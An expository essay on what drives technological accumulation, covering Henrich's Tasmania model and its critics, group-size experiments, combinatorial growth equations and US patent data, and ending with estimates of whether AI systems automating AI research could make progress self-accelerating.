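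Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up because they had little use for them in their climate. Henrich compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who ate similar food in a similar climate but had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn capes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with peoples to the north. Henrich also doubts that the tools vanished by chance, for example because the few people who knew a craft died without teaching it. He argues that random losses wouldn't be concentrated among the harder skills, and that somebody should have reinvented fishing gear over the next 3,800 years.

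Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that the Tasmanians lost their harder skills. They write that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and made seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder. This is a serious objection, because the model predicts that the hardest skills decay first. Henrich, however, describes the canoes as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming.

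Henrich lists boomerangs and fishhooks among the tools that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed", and thinks that fishing would be a puzzle for his critics either way. But whether the tools were lost or never developed matters for testing the model. If mainlanders invented some of them after the sea rose, Tasmania is evidence at most that small groups invent less, not that groups below a threshold size lose skills.

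The predicted decline also seems too fast. With 800 learners and a difficulty of 8, average skill would fall by about 0.7 per generation. After nine generations, it would have fallen by as much as the original gap between the best maker and the average. The bone tools took some 4,500 years to disappear, or about 180 generations. For such a slow decline, the number of learners would have to stay within about 4 percent of the threshold, unless people kept switching to simpler versions that they could almost maintain. Henrich does expect a gradual shift to simpler versions.

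Tasmania has another weakness as a natural experiment. The sea rose because the ice age was ending, so the climate and the food supply changed along with the number of people in contact.

### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues also question whether people copy the most skilled. Studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the most common method, group size has no clear effect on skill.

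Henrich had considered a mixed case, in which people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise. He calculated that this slows all change but leaves the threshold the same. His equation implies that children lose nothing when they copy their parents, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. But dropping this assumption raises the threshold by at most a factor of 1/p, because enough people copying the best can keep the skill alive by themselves. If four in five learners copy a parent, the skill needs at most five times as many people. So the objection is decisive only if hardly anyone seeks out experts. Researchers found that people in Fiji learn about fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants from more successful people, though people elsewhere learn in other ways.

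Vaesen's earlier paper *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* takes up a suggestion by Bentley and O'Brien that Henrich's result may also depend on how he assumes the quality of copies varies. If quality follows a normal bell curve, very good copies are rarer than Henrich assumes. Going from 1,000 learners to 4,000 then improves the best copy by only about a third as much as under his assumption, measured in standard deviations.

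The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defines complexity by how strongly the parts of a technology depend on one another, and finds that population then plays a much smaller role. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014) describes simulations in which people must know simpler things before they can learn harder ones. Populations of 100, 225 and 400 behaved almost identically in these simulations.

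### Experiments with group size

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in which they earned points by making an arrowhead or a fishing net. According to a news report in Nature, the net earned more points but was harder to make. The students watched demonstrations of both tasks in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then worked individually for 15 rounds. After each round, they could see the scores of the others in their group and study how one of them had made his tool.

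Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups improved their designs more often and that the improvements spread quickly because members copied whatever worked best. The larger groups also lost less of their skill and were more likely to keep both tools in use. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The result therefore seems to depend on how one scores a group's performance.

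Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied how many people each learner could watch. In one experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software over ten laboratory generations, each of which learned from the one before. Skill rose steadily when learners could watch five people but didn't improve when they could watch only one. Another experiment began with people trained as experts in tying knots. Skill declined in later generations, but faster among learners who could watch only one person. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone who could watch five people was more skilled than those who could watch one. Together, the experiments reproduced the improvement and the decay in Henrich's model.

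Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found a benefit from larger groups when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each learner saw one earlier plane, but not when learners saw two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane. The experimenters suspect that seeing more planes overloaded the learners' memory and made it harder to copy selectively. More examples seem to help only if learners can tell which one is best and understand how it works.

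These groups were tiny compared with Tasmania's population. In Henrich's equation, the effect of adding models depends on the ratio of the new number to the old, so going from one model to five should help slightly more than going from 1,000 to 4,000. The experiments support the idea for small groups, but none tested whether the same rule holds for thousands of people.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the group size at six and varied whose results each player could see. Their 144 students mixed virtual ingredients, three at a time, to make a remedy for a virus. Certain mixtures yielded new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies needed ingredients from both. In 12 groups, everyone saw the results of the other five players after every trial. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. For the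 first 36 of 72 trials, these players saw only their partner's results, and after that they took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the third ingredient on both paths, but none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but then their members all copied the first good solution, and on average these groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials. The separate pairs in the partly connected groups often followed different paths, so they had different solutions to combine when they met.

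More contact always helps in Henrich's model, so this result shows that the model leaves out something important. But copying was effortless in this game, so the isolated pairs ran little risk of losing what they knew, whereas real groups that small would lose skills. Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) also concluded in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate fragmentation maximizes accumulation.

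### Fishing tools in Oceania and toolkits elsewhere

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the link between population size and real technology by comparing the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and the working parts in each. In two of their examples, cited by the science writer Ridley, a stick for prying clams off the reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones.

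However, the number of kinds of tool grew much more slowly than the population. In Kline and Boyd's data, Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but about 5.5 times as many kinds of tool, or about 24 percent more for each doubling of the population.

Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival cause, and found eight. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's and a study of 45 small-scale food-producing societies, supported population size as a cause. Of the other six, four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, which is roughly how likely the food supply is to fail. One found effects of both risk and mobility, and one pointed to a change in ecological and demographic conditions.

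Even the two favourable studies did not control for specialization. Larger societies can support full-time canoe-builders, who get more practice. That practice, rather than the larger number of people to copy, may explain why larger societies have better tools.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* also reports an effect of population, in a sample of 40 societies. Most of the negative results, however, come from hunter-gatherers, and *Expanding the causal menu* cites several surveys in which risk predicts their toolkits better than population density does. One possible reason for the negative results is that the studies counted the wrong people. N in Henrich's model is everyone who learns from one another, and a small band on a continent can learn from its neighbours. Kline and Boyd had objected to earlier negative studies on this ground, because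 those studies used continental populations without data on contact.

That objection is fair, and errors in measuring N would also make a real effect look weaker than it is. But supporters of the hypothesis can use the objection to dismiss any negative result until someone measures contact separately, for instance from trade goods found far from their source. Henrich, Boyd and seven others defended their approach in a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* rejects both the island and the Tasmanian evidence.

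### Whether accumulation speeds up

Even if larger groups accumulate more techniques, accumulation need not accelerate. In Henrich's model, a group of constant size improves a skill by the same amount each generation, as long as the difficulty stays the same. If better versions are harder to learn, improvement slows and then stops, though at a higher level in a larger group. With β at 1, a group of 1,000 learners can maintain skills up to a difficulty of about 7.5, and a group of a million up to about 14.4.

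The Swedish researcher Magnus Enquist and three colleagues addressed the speed of accumulation directly in *Why Does Human Culture Increase Exponentially?* (2008). They started from historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries, which had grown exponentially. Their simplest model is

dx/dt = γ − λ × x

where x is the amount of culture, γ is the rate at which people create new items, and λ is the share that they lose each year. If people create 10 items a year and lose 1 percent of the existing ones, culture levels off at 1,000 items. Halving the losses raises the ceiling to 2,000. If people lost nothing at all, culture would grow by 10 items every year, which is still not exponential. So better copying can't produce exponential growth by itself.

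To get an exponential, Enquist and colleagues let existing culture make people more creative:

dx/dt = γ + δ × x − λ × x

If every 100 cultural items inspire three new ones a year and people lose one, culture eventually grows by 2 percent a year and doubles about every 35 years. The growth is exponential because creativity is assumed to rise in proportion to culture, and faster than losses do. If creativity instead rose with the square root of existing culture, losses would eventually catch up and culture would level off.

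This is close to Kurzweil's first feedback loop, with the same exponent of 1. Enquist and colleagues show why copying isn't enough, but growing counts of poems and discoveries don't confirm their explanation, because population growth can also produce them. If each person's creativity stays constant and the population grows by 2 percent a year, total culture will eventually grow by 2 percent a year too. Recent works are also more likely to survive and be counted, as with Modis's milestones.

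An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving groups of equal size different amounts of existing culture and measuring how much each group adds to it. The group-size experiments weren't designed to do this. In Derex and Boyd's game, the programmers decided how much each new ingredient was worth, so the scores can't show how returns change as real technology advances. Jigsaw puzzles limit how much a group can add, because nobody can improve a finished puzzle.

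Group size could still produce acceleration if better techniques increased the number of people. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which some inventions let the land support a larger population, which can then maintain more techniques. In that model, small increases in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of techniques. Hawaii had far more people than Malekula, but the difference in their kinds of fishing gear was much less than proportional. With a relationship that weak, the feedback between population and techniques would sustain itself only if 1 percent more techniques supported over 3 percent more people. Kremer estimated about 3 percent for populations limited by land, so the feedback would not quite sustain itself, though kinds of fishing gear are a poor measure of technology as a whole.

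The archaeological record contains a speed-up that group size might explain. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues (2009) attributed a later burst of complex tools and ornaments to population density, which they estimated from genetic data. Vaesen and colleagues point out that, by newer genetic estimates, the population was shrinking at the time of the burst in Africa and unusually small at the time of the burst in Europe. The usual alternative explanation is better brains, but a lasting change in the brain would not easily explain why many of the African innovations disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and came back later.

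## New technologies built by combining old ones

Enquist and colleagues could explain exponential growth only by assuming that existing culture makes people more creative. It may do so because inventors build new things out of old ones, so each invention becomes a part for later inventions. The number of possible combinations then grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 different pairs, while a hundred parts make 4,950, or 110 times as many. The number of groups of three or more grows even faster.

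Arthur and Polak (2004) illustrate this with radio in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other existing components to make the amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and both helped engineers build a circuit that shifts signals from one frequency to another. Combined with other parts, these circuits led to radio transmitters and receivers, and then to broadcasting.

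If inventors turned a fixed share of all possible pairs of existing parts into new parts each year, the stock of parts would grow each year by an amount roughly proportional to the square of its size. The feedback exponent would be 2, as in Kremer's model of population, but growth would be hyperbolic even with a constant number of inventors. This is probably the most direct mechanism for Kurzweil's first loop.

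Few people doubt that inventions are combinations. *Scientific Creativity*, a review of psychological research, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions which found that every one involved a combination. But if this is true of all inventions, it was true when progress was slow as well as when it was fast, so it can't by itself explain why the pace changed.

### Circuits that evolved from a single gate

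In a 2006 journal article, the economist Brian Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak simulated this process on a computer. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. Logic circuits suit this kind of simulation because a program can work out exactly what any combination of them does.

The simulation started with a single part, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and gives 0 only if both are 1. At each step the program randomly chose up to 12 parts, randomly wired them together, and compared the results with a list of useful functions. The list included simple logical operations, comparisons of two numbers, and the addition of binary numbers of up to 8 bits. The program kept a circuit if it came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or if it did the same job with fewer components. The program could then use that circuit as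 a single part in later combinations.

Within 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits that performed AND and OR on eight inputs, a circuit that checked whether two 4-bit numbers were equal, and a 4-bit adder, though not all in the same run. An 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps, but only after Arthur and Polak had shortened the list to functions that help with addition. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. (In his later book, Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology*, credits the 8-bit adder to "several of the runs" and doesn't mention the shortened list.)

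Blind trial and error would never have found the 8-bit adder. The adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and a circuit with that many could perform any of more than 10^177,554 functions, only one of which is correct addition. The program succeeded by building on simpler circuits it had already found and kept. Arthur also describes long periods of little progress, followed by the arrival of a key circuit and a burst of others that used it.

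### Removing the stepping stones

One such key circuit was the full adder, which adds two bits and a bit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the shortened list, the program failed to find a 2-bit adder in a million steps, even though the 2-bit adder was still on the list. Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size also worked less well, so the program needed suitable intermediate goals.

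This is a causal test because Arthur and Polak changed only whether the full adder, an intermediate goal, was on the list, and kept the starting gate, the wiring rules and the other goals the same. Nobody can run such a comparison on the history of computing. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because it had kept imperfect circuits that were on the way to a full adder. The goal therefore mattered because it made the program keep these partial circuits.

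The test can't show how much real industries depend on intermediate goals. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs in advance, but real needs come from customers and from technologies themselves. They also chose functions whose harder versions repeat the easier ones in simple patterns. When they set random functions as the final goals, the program often couldn't reach them. Unlike the program, engineers don't wire parts together at random. Someone who understood binary addition could design a full adder even if nobody had asked for one.

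Arthur infers that radar might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. He may be right, but the simulation shows only that such dependence is possible. Evidence that radar did depend on them has to come from its history.

The simulation also does not show progress accelerating without limit. Each step ended as soon as the program found a useful circuit, so the collection could grow by only about one circuit per step, no matter how many combinations had become possible.

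### The combinatorial equation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a paper he co-wrote, turn this idea into an equation:

M(next) = M + P × (α1 × M + α2 × pairs + α3 × triples + …)

Here M is the number of kinds of goods, and "pairs" and "triples" are the numbers of groups of two and three one can form from them. Each α is the relative chance that a group of a given size yields a useful new good, and it is smaller for larger groups. The first term covers changes to a single good, such as improving an axe. P raises or lowers all the chances together.

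The equation's behaviour is easiest to see if only groups of two or more items count and each group has the same chance α of success. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts with two items and lets every combination succeed (α = 1). The number of items then runs 2, 3, 7, 127, and at the next step about 10^38. If only one combination in a hundred succeeds (α = 0.01), growth starts much more slowly. The third item takes about 52 steps, the fourth another 16, the fifth 6 and the sixth 3, but by step 85 there are more than ten billion items.

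The waiting times shrink so fast because a new item can take the place of an old one in any combination, which at least doubles the number of possibilities. Each wait is therefore at most half as long as the one before, so the waits add up to a finite time. An equation that moves in steps never reaches infinity, but a continuous version does.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance and the loss of items to the equation. In their example, which starts with 10 items and loses none, the explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12. When they gave each item a 1 percent chance of disappearing at each step, seven of ten simulations exploded and three died out.

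Scholars have attributed the Industrial Revolution to Calvinism, English political institutions, the exploitation of workers and much else. Koppl and colleagues use the equation to argue that no special cause was needed, because people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and such tinkering was bound to produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

This argument shows only that the takeoff would happen eventually. The waiting time is inversely proportional to P, so if the process took 200,000 years, a P only 1 percent lower would have delayed the takeoff by about 2,000 years. Koppl and colleagues accept that P falls when rulers seize inventors' property. The institutions and beliefs that Koppl and colleagues set aside could therefore still have determined when and where the takeoff happened, which is what most of the rival explanations are about.

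### Which of the numbers anyone could measure

Koppl and colleagues chose their parameters to fit world output from AD 1 to 2015. They took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from the model. Population rose more than fortyfold over that period. In their equations, if equipment keeps pace with output, population growth alone raises output more than fortyfold, even without new inventions. Much of the curve's steep rise therefore comes from the population data put into the model. Steel and colleagues reply to a similar objection that output per person has the same general shape. This is true, but it adds only one more curve for the model to fit.

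The starting number of goods is a greater problem. Koppl and colleagues set it at 50 or 88 for AD 1. Steel and colleagues estimate that people had several hundred kinds of stone tool by the end of the last ice age and perhaps thousands of tools in ancient Mesopotamia, so M in the fitted model can't be a count of real goods. Starting from 5,000 goods instead of 50 would multiply the possible groups of four, the largest the model allows, by more than 100 million, and the chances of success would have to be smaller to match. We can't determine from the data on output which pair of numbers is right.

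Forecasts are just as sensitive to the number of starting items. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a formula for the date of the explosion in a continuous version of the equation. In this formula, each additional starting item halves the waiting time, so miscounting the starting items by ten makes the waiting time wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The growth curve doesn't help predict the explosion either. Cortês and colleagues studied a version of the model in which people mostly improve single items and only rarely combine them. In their example, growth is almost perfectly exponential until around step 210, then explodes without an earlier sign in the data.

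Researchers could measure some of these numbers separately. Chemists who test large numbers of compounds can record how many combinations they tried and how many worked, which gives a success rate that doesn't come from a growth curve. But that rate would apply to one kind of chemistry at one time, and the equation uses a rate for technology as a whole. Researchers could also measure how quickly old parts fall out of use.

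Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) showed in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* that growth depends heavily on how many old inventions remain useful as parts. If inventors use only the latest 1,000 inventions, they always have 499,500 pairs to choose from, so the number of new inventions per year stays the same. In the paper's model, old inventions lose their usefulness gradually. If they lose it exponentially, growth is explosive at first but eventually becomes linear too. If they lose it more slowly, the feedback exponent is k × (1 − γ), where k is the number of parts in each invention and γ is how fast the parts lose their usefulness. With two parts and a γ of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential.

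Solé and colleagues also fitted a curve without ageing to recent American patents, and it reaches infinity in 2027. On this curve, the total number of patents more than quadruples between 2010 and 2024, but the actual total rose by about half, from just under 8 million to 12 million. The feedback exponent in their data was about 1 during the industrial revolution, 0.5 for most of the following century and about 2 in recent decades. If combination alone set the pace, and worked the same way throughout, the exponent should have stayed the same.

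In *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), Kauffman's group finds that the equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the big bang, of species over four billion years, and of human tools, and concludes from this that it captures something fundamental. But a curve that fits chemistry, biology and toolmaking equally well is little evidence of the particular cause in any of them. Steel and colleagues concede that an ordinary growth model would give the same shape for world output if mass production, trade and computing had raised the rate of innovation over a century or two.

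*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the equation to how language models acquire new abilities, with α again standing for the limits on which combinations occur. Such applications don't provide measured values for technology, though. *Social Physics* (2026), a survey of the wider field, still describes forecasts and policy-relevant counterfactuals as a goal.

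### More combinations than anyone can examine

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman gave the main reason to doubt that combining technologies must lead to explosive growth. He accepted that knowledge can build on itself through combination, but argued that people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Someone has to try each combination, which takes time and money.

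Suppose researchers start with 100 parts, and one pair in a hundred makes a useful new part. In one case they examine every pair within a year of its becoming possible, and in the other they can examine at most 5,000 pairs a year.

| Year | Parts if researchers examine every new pair | Parts if they examine 5,000 pairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 210 | 200 |
| 3 | 320 | 250 |
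| 4 | 620 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 350 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 7 | 2,000,000 | 450 |

The two histories are hard to tell apart for the first two years. After that, the fixed capacity limits what would have been explosive growth to a steady 50 new parts a year. By year 7 the researchers have examined only about a third of the possible pairs. The backlog grows every year but no longer affects the rate of progress. Percentage progress per researcher falls, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

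In this situation, the stock of parts cannot grow faster in the long run, in percentage terms, than search capacity, so the underlying cause is again the number of people at work. For combination to sustain exponential growth by itself, search capacity would have to rise in proportion to the stock of parts, for example because some new parts are instruments for testing others. Nobody has measured whether such instruments improve testing that much. Cortês and colleagues propose a version of their equation in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work.

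Weitzman's result leaves open what role the huge number of combinations plays if it doesn't limit growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones connects that number with how the quality of ideas varies. If most combinations are poor and better ones are exponentially rarer, the best of K combinations has an average quality of about 0.577 + ln K, the same expression that Henrich used for the best of N learners. With 10 parts there are 1,024 combinations of all sizes (counting the empty one), and the best has an average quality of about 7.5. With 20 parts there are about a million, and the average quality of the best is about 14.4. So even if researchers could examine every combination, this thousandfold increase would only about double the quality of the best one.

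### Two centuries of American patents

Researchers can use patents to count combinations without relying on a growth curve. The US patent office assigns each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used these codes, which then numbered about 161,000, to study patents from 1790 to 2010. When examiners introduce a code, they also apply it to earlier patents that fit it, so the codes are consistent over the whole period.

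Youn and colleagues counted each distinct set of codes as one combination. Suppose each letter stands for a code, and the first year's two patents have the sets A and AB, while the next year's three have AB, CDE and E. There are then five patents and five codes, but only four combinations, because AB occurs twice.

Seventy-seven percent of all patents carried at least two technology codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent. New codes, patents and new combinations of codes grew together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer while patents and combinations kept growing. Codes for the latest technologies may not exist yet, which would exaggerate the recent slowdown in new codes, but this can hardly explain a slowdown that began around 1870.

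The number of new combinations per year rose because the number of patents did. But the share of patents that introduced a new combination stayed at about 60 percent for almost two centuries, with the rest reusing a known one. That share didn't rise even though the number of possible combinations grew enormously over the same period.

A share can't exceed 100 percent, so faster progress might show up in patents per person instead. But in the counts that Huebner and Smart discussed, American patents per person had still not passed their early peak. This suggests that Americans were not producing new combinations much faster per person at the end of the twentieth century than near its beginning.

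This fits Weitzman's account better than the combinatorial equation. Inventors had no shortage of combinations to try, since 150,000 codes can form more than 11 billion pairs and inventors had used only about five million combinations of any size. The equation also requires successful combinations to become new parts, but the stock of parts, as measured by codes, hardly grew after 1870. A defender of the equation could answer that a code describes a general function, so a new device can be a useful part without having its own code. The codes can't settle this, because they record only what is new about an invention and not everything it contains.

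They do provide a measure of ageing. About 89 percent of the codes appeared on patents applied for since 2000, and 99 percent never went unused for more than seven years. By this measure, old parts stay in use, and the ageing that prevents an explosion in Solé and colleagues' model looks weak. But patents cite recent patents more often than old ones, so particular inventions may age even while their functions remain in use.

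Unlike the program in Arthur and Polak's simulation, inventors also don't search at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that random choice would repeat a combination only about once in 10,000 times, but people return to combinations that have worked. Many of the remaining possibilities are useless, such as Youn and colleagues' example of a toothbrush that makes espresso.

Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all their codes in one broad class. That share was about 30 percent after the Second World War and is now back to about half. More than half of all US patents date from after 1980, so the great increase in patenting came as inventors were combining more closely related technologies. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. Answering that would require knowing how much each combination improved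 technology, and Youn and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the inventions they counted.

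## AI systems that help to build AI systems

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". This is the extreme case of tools building better tools, and it was hard to test while people did all the research on AI. AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, so AI research has become the most direct test of Kurzweil's claim. The feedback loop may also be easier to measure in AI research than in chip design, where nobody isolated how much faster engineers worked because of better software.

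The loop has four steps. AI systems do research work, their work speeds up research, faster research leads to better AI, and better AI does more of the work. If any step is weak, the whole loop is weaker. For example, a company might let AI write all of its code but still not make faster progress, because its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that almost any technology has some feedback of this kind, so what matters is its strength. They ask whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They argue that even if machines could design machines, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines improved. I. J. Good,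 by contrast, thought that self-sustaining acceleration would "unquestionably" follow once machines had that ability.

### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, which amounts to a larger workforce. But each further improvement takes more work to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the return to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so doubling it takes as much work as everything before.

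Progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table compares returns of 1.2 and 0.8, assuming that the first doubling of research takes 12 months and that the AI systems switch to the improved software at the end of each round.

| Round | Research needed | Workforce (return 1.2) | Months | Workforce (return 0.8) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
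| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 18.2 |

With a return of 1.2, each round makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The second round needs twice as much research as the first, but a workforce 2.3 times as large finishes it sooner. All the rounds together would take less than eight years, so growth is hyperbolic. With a return of 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold while the research needed doubles, so each round takes longer than the last. AI systems would still do all the research and keep improving, but their percentage growth would slow.

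In the earlier feedback equation, a return of r gives software efficiency a feedback exponent of 2 − 1/r. The exponent is about 1.17 when r is 1.2 and 0.75 when r is 0.8.

People still do much of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that under this partial automation, an intelligence explosion would require AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to take on new ones, each fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people would become the bottleneck. If AI took on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power would have to cover more tasks, so the automated workforce wouldn't grow.

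### Estimates of the return

Researchers estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's central figures are that efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies 2.36-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

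| Kind of software | Estimate by | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the estimates don't settle whether the loop could sustain itself. The exception is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, which are also the most relevant kind of software.

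Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency grows. One of Tadepalli's sources infers from the prices of openly available models that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls 3.2-fold a year. Used alone, this figure would give a return of about 1.4. Another source attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power is used in training. That leaves only about a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years from changes that help at any scale, which would give a return of about 0.1.

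Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the published ranges, and the loop sustained itself in 49 percent of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect what researchers have published. He also calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

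The condition about new tasks looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45 and a range of 0.60 to 8.22, where 1 is enough. These figures use measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI systems software and research tasks, measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which the systems succeed half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The estimate assumes that real AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's 96 tasks, which nobody has checked.

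The estimated return also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but AI companies have also bought more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both, and find that effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year if improvements to the whole process of building a model are included. That would raise the return to 2.1.

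### Loops between research sectors

Better AI may also speed up research on chips, and better chips may speed up research on AI. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of research sectors that affect each other in this way. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this theory, argue that researchers have to measure how much progress in each sector speeds up every other sector, and then work out the combined effect.

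Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Neither sector would sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates in both. An estimate of the software loop alone could therefore miss an acceleration that the two sectors would produce together.

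Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report Davidson and his co-authors' finding that an intelligence explosion is possible in principle if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. However, a feedback loop through hardware would run much more slowly than one through software, because new chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

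There is also a financial feedback loop, like the one in Kurzweil's account of investment. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already within AI companies. But much of the companies' money still comes from investors, and the amount they invest depends both on how good AI is and on how good they expect it to become.

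### How much of the research AI systems do

The evidence is strongest for the link from AI systems to research work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and edit whole files by themselves. The news article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share of Anthropic's code written by its Claude models rose from less than 5 percent before the company released its coding agent to 80 percent, and that the amount of code per person rose eightfold.

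Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a program twice as long isn't twice as good. Anthropic has also estimated what share of its research and development Claude does with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. To get these figures, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them.

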